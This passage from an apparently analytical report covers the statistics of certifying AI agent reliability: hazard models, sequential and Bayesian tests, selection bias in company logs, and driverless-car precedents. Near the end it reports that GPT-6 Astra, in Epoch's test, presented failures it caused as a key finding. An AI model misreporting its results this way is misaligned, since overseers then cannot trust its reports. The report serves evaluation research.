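Drawing conclusions about hazards from k also requires assuming that a task that takes a person two hours behaves like the first two hours of a longer task. Otherwise, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. A ten-hour task could be more than five times as hard as a two-hour one because it is harder from the first minute, even if the hazard stays constant as the agent works.

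Zhao discusses two preprints from October 2026 that reach related conclusions. In *Three hazards under one horizon*, Pranay Mahendrakar argues that constant-hazard, step-by-step and logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. He says the choice between them hardly affects the trend in 50 percent horizons but affects every forecast at high reliability. He recommends publishing the spread of success rates across tasks, measured from repeated attempts, instead of a single average.

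*The reliability gap*, by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, measures the task length at which an agent has a 50 percent chance of succeeding on four out of four attempts. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon in METR's first release and 2.39 times shorter in the second. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard would make it four times shorter, and the measured ratios correspond to a k of about 1.6.

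An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would thus have a four-out-of-four horizon of about 17 hours. It would still be far from highly reliable at that length, succeeding in only 67 percent of single runs on a logistic curve with a slope of 0.84. It has an even chance of four successes because it nearly always solves many of the tasks.

### Experiments that follow each step

Researchers can observe the hazard directly by giving an agent a simple task of adjustable length and checking every step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first step, but their accuracy on individual steps fell as the task went on. Even Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without written reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15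 turns without an error.

To find out why, the researchers planted errors in the record of the model's earlier answers. The more errors they planted, the more mistakes the model made at a given later step, an effect they call self-conditioning. Even with an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so the length of the record mattered too. Models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning, and one of them, GPT-5, could execute more than 2,100 steps. Whether the hazard rises therefore depends on the model, and a value of k measured on one generation of models may not apply to the next.

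Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine older models on synthetic tasks of several lengths. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, a constant chance of success per step fit the results better than a sudden threshold or a straight line. However, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. This drop overstates any rise in the hazard, the chance of a first error at each step, because it includes steps taken after a first error, from which the models rarely recovered.

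One of Mittal's tasks required an agent to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model, succeeded every time on chains of two and four links and 87 percent of the time on chains of eight. If the hazard were constant, meaning the chance of failure was the same at each link, the eight-link result would predict 76 percent success at 16 links, but the actual rate was 13 percent.

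Long tasks can also contain difficulties that short ones cannot. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a ledger of 400 entries and separately scored how well it numbered each entry, processed it, and flagged any code that had appeared before. In 20 runs, the model never lost count, and its error rate in processing stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step. The hazard for flagging repeats rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first half to 1.1 percent in the second.

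Repeats 5 or 40 entries apart did not become harder to spot later in the ledger. The increase came from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as repeats and from repeats 150 or 300 entries apart, which could occur only late. A 50-entry test cannot include repeats that far apart, so no number of such tests would have revealed the model's difficulty with them. METR warns of the same gap when it says that a thousand one-hour problems do not make a long task.

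Real agent work may behave similarly. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs by 11 model families and attributed many failures to gradual drift from the sequence of tool calls that successful runs share, rather than to a single early mistake. That conclusion assumes differences between runs of the same task are random.

The rate of decline also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for completed subtasks. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on tasks of up to five minutes to 0.44 on tasks of two hours or more, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. An evaluator who measured the decline on documents and applied it to software would badly overestimate performance on long software tasks.

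### Milestone tests and what a failure erases

An evaluator can also test parts of a task to show that an agent cannot complete the whole. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the agent from a prepared state before each one, and runs it a few times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* shows that when every run fails, what the evaluator can conclude depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress.

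Suppose an agent fails all ten trials at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants to show with 97.5 percent confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1 percent. The hardest case to exclude is an agent with the same chance of passing each milestone. If that chance is 8.8 percent, the agent has a 2.5 percent chance of failing all 40 trials (0.912^40). Its chance of passing four milestones in a row is then 0.088^4, or about 0.006 percent.

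If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successful attempts in a row, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. In B attempts, such a streak can start at only B − 3 points. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays within 1 percent for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this limit to 185 attempts.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere among its attempts. The probability of that is 0.8 percent in 10 attempts and 1.2 percent in 11, so the same 40 failures cover a budget of only 10 attempts. An agent that saves its work to files and can resume from them is closer to this case.

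In the proof, the evaluator can leave some milestones untested and assume that the agent always passes them. An evaluator certifying high reliability from steps can't do this, because the agent might usually fail at an untested step.

Both uses depend on prepared states being representative. For the all-fail certificate, the agent's chance of passing a milestone during real use must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened earlier in the attempt. The milestone tests do not check this condition, which can fail even when the average pass rates match. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of starting with the right approach. If it does, it passes every milestone, and otherwise it passes none. Separate tests would show a 10 percent success rate at each of two milestones. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 percent chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 10 percent.

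Keeping progress also changes the calculation for a reliable agent. If the agent can detect a failed step and retry it once, each attempt in a 20-step task needs to succeed only 97.8 percent of the time for the whole task to reach 99 percent, because both attempts fail on 0.05 percent of steps. If the steps are equally hard, 133 straight passes on single attempts would certify the 97.8 percent rate, compared with the 5,962 passes needed without a retry. These figures assume that the second attempt is independent of the first. If one failure in ten always recurs on the retry, reliability on the whole task drops to about 95 percent.

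### The same task at several lengths

An evaluator has to observe the same task at several lengths to separate a rising hazard from differences between tasks. Zhao proposes nested tasks, such as the first 10 hours, the first 20 hours and all 40 hours of one project, with repeated runs of each. Because the project stays the same, a mixture of easy and hard projects cannot be mistaken for a change in hazard. Planting mistakes in the agent's earlier work, as Sinha and colleagues did, would also show whether agents recover from errors or compound them.

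Suppose an agent completes the first 20 hours of such projects 90 percent of the time. A constant hazard predicts 81 percent success at 40 hours, and a hazard with k = 2 predicts 66 percent. About 50 independent 40-hour runs would usually be enough to distinguish the two, using a test with at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting the constant hazard.

The comparison takes many more runs at the reliability levels that a strict pause trigger would use. If the agent completes the first 20 hours 99 percent of the time, the two predictions for 40 hours are 98 and 96 percent. Telling them apart takes more than 400 runs, whereas certifying 99 percent reliability without a hazard model takes 299.

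## Prior knowledge and tests that can stop early

Certifying 99 percent reliability takes 299 straight passes if the evaluator fixes the number of trials in advance and relies only on their results. An evaluator can sometimes run fewer trials by also using prior knowledge about the agent, or by deciding after each trial whether to continue. However, using prior knowledge makes the certificate depend on a belief that may be wrong, and deciding after each trial saves few trials when the agent is good.

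### Updating a prior belief

A Bayesian calculation starts from a *prior distribution* over possible reliabilities, usually a beta distribution because updating it takes only addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the agent passes x of n trials, the updated or *posterior* distribution is Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Here a and b act roughly like counts of passes and failures from before the test.

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, under which every reliability from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After n straight passes, the posterior probability that the agent is less than 99 percent reliable is 0.99^(n + 1). This falls below 5 percent at 298 passes, one fewer than are needed without a prior.

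A larger saving requires an informative prior. Suppose the previous model passed 200 tasks in a row from the same population, and the evaluator counts those passes as if the new model had achieved them. The prior is then Beta(201, 1), and the new model needs only 98 passes. The next table shows what happens if the new model is worse than the old one.

| Weight given to the old model's 200 passes | Passes the new model needs | Chance of a certificate if just below 99 percent reliable | Chance if 98 percent reliable |
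|---|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | 5 percent | 0.2 percent |
| One quarter | 248 | 8 percent | 0.7 percent |
| One half | 198 | 14 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Full | 98 | 37 percent | 14 percent |

In every row, the evaluator ends up 95 percent sure that the new model meets the threshold. That figure is only as accurate as the prior. The last two columns show how much protection against false certificates the evaluator gives up.

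For a pause trigger, the previous model's record may not help, because if that model had not reached the threshold, its failures count too. Suppose it passed 97 of 100 tasks. An evaluator who starts from a uniform prior and gives all 100 results full weight would need 672 straight passes from the new model, more than twice as many as without the old record.

### When nothing has failed yet

The choice of prior matters most when no trial has failed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, compared several priors that statisticians consider uninformative. After ten trials without an event, the 95 percent upper limit on the event's rate was 24 percent under a uniform prior and arbitrarily close to zero under others. For an agent with ten straight passes, the lower bound on reliability could therefore be anywhere from 76 percent to almost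 100 percent.

Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old one caused serious reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and the new one had caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the new agent's reaction rate. They instead assumed that the new agent was probably about as safe as the old one, with a 95 percent chance that its reaction rate was below 0.75 percent. With that assumption, the same 167 patients gave an upper limit of 0.11 percent.

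By the usual count, that prior was equivalent to only 28 patients, but reaching the same limit with the rule of three would take about 2,700 patients without a reaction. Before anyone had treated a patient, the prior already gave a more than 95 percent probability that the reaction rate was below 1 percent. An evaluator with an equally confident prior about an agent could certify 99 percent reliability without running any trials.

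Winkler and colleagues nevertheless prefer an honest prior to a deliberately cautious one, because a cautious estimate of one quantity can make the estimate of another less cautious. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8 percent if the false-positive rate was set at the rule of three's upper limit, and 5.3 percent if it was set at the researchers' best estimate. Similarly, a low estimate of an agent's reliability is cautious for a company that will depend on the agent, but not for a regulator who worries about what a highly reliable agent could do.

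### The precedent of life-critical software

Engineers faced an extreme version of this problem decades ago, when some safety-critical systems had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*). If the failure rate is constant, certifying that at 95 percent confidence takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years on one machine or 342 years on a thousand machines running in parallel.

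Two papers from 1993 concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability with the means available. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini considered evidence besides testing, such as the record of faults found and fixed, models of the system's structure, and good engineering practice. Combining these sources raised the level of reliability that engineers could validate, but not enough.

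In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion, including for systems that run several separately written programs as a safeguard. The case for such systems depends on the assumption that the programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same run only once in a million runs.

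AI agents violate that assumption badly when they share a model. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had two copies of one model work in sequence on thousands of assignments. In 90 percent of the cases where at least one copy failed, both did. An evaluator therefore cannot certify a pair of agents by testing each one and multiplying their failure rates.

The thresholds in a pause rule are far less demanding than those for life-critical software. If the hazard is constant, certifying 99 percent reliability on 40-hour tasks takes about 11,900 hours of failure-free work, or 1/250,000 of the hours that the one-in-a-billion requirement implies. That much testing is possible in principle, but evaluators will be tempted to shorten it by relying partly on prior belief.

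### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini, Bishop, Povyakalo, Zhao and others developed a way to use prior knowledge without inventing a complete prior distribution. The evaluator states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the evaluator then updates every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the worst result.

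Suppose that, before testing, an evaluator is 80 percent sure that an agent is at least 99.9 percent reliable and has no other opinion. The worst prior puts the 80 percent at exactly 99.9 percent reliability and the remaining 20 percent just below 99 percent, where a bad agent is hardest to detect. After n straight passes, the odds that the agent meets a 99 percent threshold are:

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.999 / 0.99)^n

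To be 95 percent sure, the evaluator needs odds of 19 to 1, which takes 173 passes to reach. The table shows the same calculation for other starting beliefs.

| Prior belief that reliability is at least 99.9 percent | Straight passes needed | Chance of a certificate if the agent is just below 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 326 | 4 percent |
| 80 percent | 173 | 18 percent |
| 90 percent | 83 | 43 percent |
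| 95 percent | 0 | 100 percent |

The method makes conservative assumptions about anything the evaluator left unspecified, but it assumes the stated belief is correct. An evaluator who starts out overconfident will therefore still issue too many certificates.

The belief also has to concern a reliability level above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 99 percent and the evaluator says only that the agent has an 80 percent chance of meeting it. The worst prior then puts the agent's reliability either at exactly 99 percent or just below it. Those two cases can't be distinguished by counting passes, so confidence that the agent meets the threshold stays at 80 percent however many trials it passes. As the evaluator's beliefs become more detailed, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian calculation, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of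 Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may not be independent. It also describes earlier work in which the prior belief gave some probability to the software having no faults. That can be reasonable for a short program that engineers have checked line by line, but it is hard to see what evidence would support it for a language model doing week-long research.

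### Wald's sequential test

The alternative is to leave the prior out and let the results decide when to stop. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, published in 1945, compares two hypotheses after every trial. Suppose an evaluator wants to certify 95 percent reliability and expects a good agent to be 99 percent reliable. The test keeps a running ratio, which starts at 1 and shows how much better the results fit 99 percent than 95 percent:

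- a pass multiplies the ratio by 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.042
- a failure multiplies it by 0.01 / 0.05, or 0.2.

If the evaluator accepts a 5 percent risk of each kind of error, they certify the agent when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, and end the test without certifying it when the ratio falls to 1/19. An agent with no failures reaches 19 after 72 passes, because ln 19 / ln 1.042 is 71.4. Each failure divides the ratio by five, which takes 39 more passes to make up.

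| Failures so far | Total passes needed for a certificate | Test ends if the latest failure comes by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | |
| 1 | 111 | never |
| 2 | 150 | trial 8 |
| 3 | 189 | trial 48 |
| 4 | 228 | trial 88 |

An agent that is 99 percent reliable is certified about 97 percent of the time, and its test takes roughly 112 trials on average. An agent that is 95 percent reliable is certified 5 percent of the time, and its test takes about 79 trials on average. A fixed-size test with similar error rates takes 181 trials and allows four failures. *AgentAssay* restates the classical result that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two reliabilities being compared.

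The early-stopping test has some drawbacks. It needs at least 72 passes to certify an agent, compared with 59 for a fixed-size test that permits no failures. It also has no maximum length. An agent that is about 97.5 percent reliable, between the two hypotheses, takes about 160 trials on average, and an individual test can run much longer. If the threshold is 99 percent and a good agent is 99.9 percent reliable, the test needs at least 326 passes and takes roughly 400 trials on average for a good agent, compared with 628 for a comparable fixed-size test.

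Testing a bad agent takes much less time. An agent that succeeds on half of its tasks usually fails twice within the first eight trials, which ends the test. This result rejects the 99 percent hypothesis but does not by itself rule out 95 percent. To do that, the evaluator can run a similar test of 95 percent against 80 percent, in which a failure multiplies the ratio by 4 and a pass by 0.84. Three failures in the first nine trials take the ratio past 20, which is enough to rule out 95 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. An agent that succeeds half the time has about a 90 percent chance of failing that often. Certifying an agent at the same threshold takes dozens of successes. This difference is useful for a policy that depends on quick evidence that agents are still unreliable.

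The evaluator must fix both hypotheses before the test, and if one of them depends on an estimate, the error rate can be higher than intended. *Many Steps into One* (2026) gives the example of testing whether a stored routine can safely replace an agent's step-by-step reasoning. The accuracy required of the routine depends on the agent's own accuracy, which is unknown. If the agent is right 90 percent of the time and the intended error rate is 5 percent, estimating the agent's accuracy from 20 runs raises the error rate to 34 percent. With 1,000 runs, the error rate is still 8 percent. A policy that requires agents to match "human reliability", measured on a few dozen people, would have the same problem.

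### Stopping when the score looks good

Giving an agent a second chance on a fixed-size test raises the risk of a false certificate, and each further chance raises it more. Suppose the evaluator calculates the ordinary 95 percent lower confidence bound on reliability after every trial and issues a certificate as soon as that bound reaches 95 percent. The agent can then pass at trial 59 with no failures, at trial 93 with one, at trial 124 with two, and so on. An agent whose true reliability is exactly 95 percent has a 4.8 percent chance of passing at trial 59. Its chance of having passed by trial 181 is about 12 percent, and this keeps rising as testing continues.

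Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, found the same effect in simulations of robot tests. When they repeated a standard fixed-size test after each new pair of trials, its error rate exceeded the 5 percent limit. They also warn against the common practice of adding trials after an inconclusive result and testing again.

Stopping early is harmless once the agent has failed too many times to be certified. If the plan allows four failures in 181 trials and the agent fails for the fifth time at trial 60, the remaining 121 trials cannot change the outcome.

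### Bounds that hold at every look

A *confidence sequence* lets an evaluator check the results after every trial. It gives a new interval each time, and the probability that all the intervals contain the true value is at least 95 percent. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses this definition for evaluating game-playing agents. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this guarantee is equivalent to the interval being valid whenever the evaluator stops, even if the decision to stop depends on the data.

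The simplest method divides the error allowance among all possible looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives the look after trial n a share of 6 / (π² × n²). The shares add up to 1, so the total error stays within 5 percent even if testing never ends. The paper combines this schedule with Hoeffding's inequality, which performs badly for pass rates near 100 percent, so certifying 95 percent reliability would take almost 4,200 straight passes.

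Another method needs far fewer trials and treats the test as a series of bets. The evaluator starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the agent is at most 95 percent reliable. A pass multiplies the money by 1.042 and a failure by 0.2, the same factors as in Wald's test. If the agent is exactly 95 percent reliable, the bets are fair, because 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 equals 1. Jean Ville proved that money staked on fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing twentyfold. The evaluator can therefore certify the agent whenever the total reaches 20, however many times anyone has checked the results.

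This takes 73 straight passes, 14 more than the fixed-size test. In return, the evaluator can pause, continue or add trials after any result. Making the same kind of bet against each possible value of the agent's reliability gives a lower bound that stays valid no matter how often the evaluator checks the results.

An evaluator can safely use prior knowledge to set the size of the bets. One who expects 99.9 percent reliability can bet more aggressively and certify the agent after 60 straight passes. If that expectation is wrong, each failure takes 78 passes to offset instead of 39, but the risk of a false certificate stays at 5 percent. *AnyRank* (2026), a method for ranking robot control programs, also allows a prior while keeping its guarantees for small samples.

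*AgentAssay* uses prior knowledge in a riskier way, by giving Wald's test a head start based on the results of an earlier version of the agent. If the two versions differ, the error rate can grow by a factor that depends on the size of the head start. According to the paper, the increase stays small when the earlier record has at most 20 trials. But in its own example of 90 against 80 percent reliability, 20 straight passes by the earlier version can multiply the error rate by as much as 10.5. A head start of that size is more than half of the twentyfold growth that a certificate requires.

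Tests based on betting also don't require fully independent trials. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that the certificate requires only a limit on each trial's expected result, given everything before it. In their tests, the rate of false certificates never exceeded 4.7 percent. Repeated runs of one task still don't count as separate trials, because the bet is no longer fair once earlier passes make the next one more likely.

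### Retesting each new version

A developer that tests every new version until one passes is also taking repeated looks. Suppose each version is just below 95 percent reliable and takes the 59-trial test. The chance of at least one false certificate is 39 percent after ten versions and exceeds 50 percent at the fourteenth. Each test still has at most a 5 percent chance of falsely certifying its version, but a developer that acts on the first certificate will be wrong far more often than that.

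If the evaluator knows there will be ten versions, dividing the allowance equally gives each a 0.5 percent risk. Each version must then pass 104 trials in a row to certify 95 percent reliability, or 528 to certify 99 percent. If the number of versions is unknown, the evaluator can apply the schedule from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* to versions instead of trials. For a 95 percent threshold, the first version then needs 69 straight passes, the second 96 and the tenth 158.

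### Trials saved on robots and AI agents

Sequential tests save the most trials when the success rates being compared are far apart. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues compared two versions of a robot control program that folded a towel in 56 and 92 percent of 50 trials. Sequential tests would have settled the comparison after 17 to 23 trials of each version. For a robot cleaning up a spill under familiar and unfamiliar conditions, with success rates of 80 and 28 percent, 7 to 14 trials of each were enough. But in two comparisons with gaps of 8 and 9 percentage points, no method reached a decision after 100 trials of each. A 99 percent reliable agent is only 4 points above a 95 percent threshold, although success rates vary less near 100 percent, which reduces the number of trials needed to detect a gap of a given size.

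Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) replayed a larger set of robot comparisons in *Beyond Binary Success*. With pass/fail scores, sequential tests reduced the number of physical trials by 16 to 25 percent. With partial credit for completed subtasks, they reduced it by about 45 percent. An evaluator can use partial credit to show that one agent is better than another, but reliability depends only on finished tasks, so an agent that always completes 90 percent of the work has a reliability of zero.

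*AgentAssay* reports a larger saving in trials for AI agents, but most of it came from certifying a lower reliability. Its sequential test stopped after 22 trials instead of 100, across four models and three kinds of short task. The agents passed every trial, so the test stopped as early as its boundaries allowed. Twenty-two straight passes certify a reliability of about 87 percent, while 100 would have certified 97 percent.

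## Records from real use and the judgment of staff

An AI company's own staff may give its agents more long tasks in a week than any test suite contains. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If each task took an agent one such workday, 100 researchers would produce 570 results a day, nearly twice the 299 trials needed to certify 99 percent reliability.

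The tasks are also getting longer. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyzed usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. They found that the share of individual users who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026.

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. The companies' logs could supply enough trials, but nobody draws the tasks at random, people often help the agent, and some failures are never recorded.

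### OpenAI's task-completion data

OpenAI published success rates from its own research work in November 2026, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The figures are estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
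| 2 to 4 hours | 23 percent | 46 percent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 percent | 35 percent |

Researchers had chosen which tasks to give to agents. OpenAI had described its grading in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison.

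Leaving out uncertain outcomes matters little when the success rate is 46 percent but a great deal when it is near 99 percent. Suppose a log holds 1,000 tasks, of which 891 passed, 9 failed and 100 were uncertain. The success rate among graded tasks is 99 percent. If ten of the uncertain tasks failed and the rest passed, the rate for all 1,000 is 98.1 percent, and if all 100 failed, it is 89.1 percent. An evaluator who wants to certify reliability should count every uncertain task as a failure unless someone can determine its outcome.

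The rates also vary by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents completed an estimated 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. Suppose agents always complete 25 percent of one kind of task and 79 percent of another. If the second kind grows from 0 to 39 percent of the delegated work, the overall rate rises from 25 to 46 percent even though the agents have not improved.

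That is almost the whole rise that OpenAI measured for two-to-four-hour tasks. Other evidence makes it very likely that the agents improved, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. It had already noted in its September report a marked increase in the use of agents to monitor runs, which was the work with the 79 percent success rate.

Selection may also explain why success falls so slowly with task length. If the hazard of failure were constant, a success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours would fall to 21 percent (0.46 squared) on tasks of four to eight hours, but OpenAI's figure is 35 percent. Researchers may be handing over only the longer tasks they expect an agent to manage, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks would have the same effect.

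In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI gave no success rate for tasks of that length, so the claim is only that the system can complete them at least some of the time.

### Tasks that people keep for themselves

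People who work with agents every day learn which tasks to do themselves. Suppose that 5 percent of a laboratory's tasks are awkward in a way its staff can recognise, and that the agent fails 20 percent of these and 0.5 percent of the others. Its reliability across all the tasks is then 98.5 percent, too low for a 99 percent certificate.

Suppose that the staff keep four of every five awkward tasks for themselves. The log then holds one awkward task for every 95 ordinary ones, and the agent's success rate in the log is 99.3 percent. The table shows what an evaluator would conclude from the usual calculation if the number of failures equaled its expected value.

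| Tasks in the log | Failures | Lower bound | True reliability on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 98.69 percent | 98.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 70 | 99.15 percent | 98.5 percent |
| 100,000 | 703 | 99.25 percent | 98.5 percent |

The evaluator would rightly withhold the certificate after 1,000 tasks but wrongly issue it after 10,000, because the bound then allows for only about 0.15 percentage points of sampling error, while the selection bias is nearly 0.8 points. More data would only increase the evaluator's confidence in the wrong answer. Even if staff spotted and kept only half of the awkward tasks, the logged success rate would be 99.0 percent, already at the threshold.

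The choice of tasks can also make the log understate the agent's reliability. A researcher with nothing to lose may give the agent a task that looks hopeless, and do a simple one personally because explaining it would take longer. The size of the log doesn't show whether this bias or the opposite one is stronger.

A developer could remove this bias by assigning tasks at random, for example by sending one in 20 of all incoming tasks to an agent, whatever the staff preferred. A perfect record on 299 such tasks would be better evidence than the 100,000 in the table. However, agents would sometimes botch tasks that a person would have done properly, which is presumably why the staff kept those tasks for themselves.

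Selective delegation is less of a problem when the goal is to show that an agent is unreliable. If people mostly delegate tasks that suit the agent, its success rate on other tasks is probably even lower.

### Help along the way

Reliability covers only tasks the agent completes without help. According to OpenAI's September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Counting every finished task as a success would therefore have given a rate more than twice the unaided one.

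Interventions are also hard to interpret, because the person may have rescued an agent that was about to fail or interrupted one that would have succeeded. As with cheating, an evaluator should count these runs as failures when certifying that an agent is reliable, and as successes when ruling out that it is.

The rate of intervention also depends on who is using the agent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, interrupted it in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 percent. If each turn carries the same risk of an interruption, a new user would let 36 percent of 20-turn sessions run without interruption, and an experienced user 15 percent.

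The experienced users were also more likely to let Claude Code act without approving each step, so they may have changed how they supervised it without the agent being any worse. Comparing unaided success rates between the two groups would measure the users as well as the agent.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that AI performs. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The figure is informative about how the company works, but work done with that much human help would not count as reliable. Claude also generated some of the ratings used to calculate the figure.

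### Failures that nobody notices

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, grades agents on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and applies the standards it expects of employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the items on its scoring lists. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of the outputs if a person had submitted it. In November it tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

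Partial credit does not count towards reliability, so each leading model failed in all five categories of work in the October test. If each category is one independent trial, five failures in five trials rule out a reliability above 45 percent.

Even this small test had a selection problem. Epoch had removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Counting that task as a success would raise the upper bound for Fable 5.1 from 45 to 58 percent. Removing tasks once agents can do them keeps a benchmark useful for tracking progress, but it makes the agents look less reliable than they are on the whole job.

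In the October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A busy researcher might well have accepted the finding, and the log would have recorded a success instead of a failure.

If an agent is 98 percent reliable and its users notice only half of its failures, the log will show 99 percent reliability, no matter how many tasks it contains. An evaluator who knew that users caught exactly half of the failures would need 598 recorded passes in a row, instead of 299, to certify 99 percent reliability. In practice, the evaluator would have to estimate that share by having experts recheck a random sample of the recorded passes.

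That recheck is a large job. If experts examine 299 randomly chosen tasks from the log and find every result sound, they have certified 99 percent reliability on delegated tasks without using the log's own grades. Using the log saves the expense of writing the tasks and running the agent, but the results still need careful grading, which may be the larger expense for week-long research.

The company also controls the records, which makes assessment harder for outsiders. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

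### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless cars have already been through a version of this argument. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the RAND Corporation, asked in *Driving to Safety* how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans were dying in road crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing that a fleet's rate is no higher takes this many miles without a death:

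3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the required distance without a death. Each death increases that distance, just as each permitted failure increases the number of trials in a test. The distance is about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars.

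Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, has since driven about that distance carrying passengers. Its analysis of driving through June 2026 covers more than 270 million driverless miles. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

The record is strong evidence about injuries because they are common. Kalra and Paddock put the national rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, which would mean about 208 over 270 million miles. An 82 percent reduction would leave about 37, with chance variation of about six either way. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap, but the comparison still depends on matching the human drivers to the same roads and conditions.

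This distance is too short to show that Waymo has a lower death rate than human drivers. A fleet with the average human rate would have only about three deaths over it. Even if Waymo had none, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. The record also includes a crash in January 2025 that killed one person, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

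A fair comparison has to include that crash, even though nobody blames the Waymo for it, because the national rate counts deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the upper bound rises to about 1.76 per 100 million miles. A fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have one death or none about 21 percent of the time. The mileage therefore isn't enough to certify that the cars are less deadly than human drivers, and it doesn't show that they are deadlier either.

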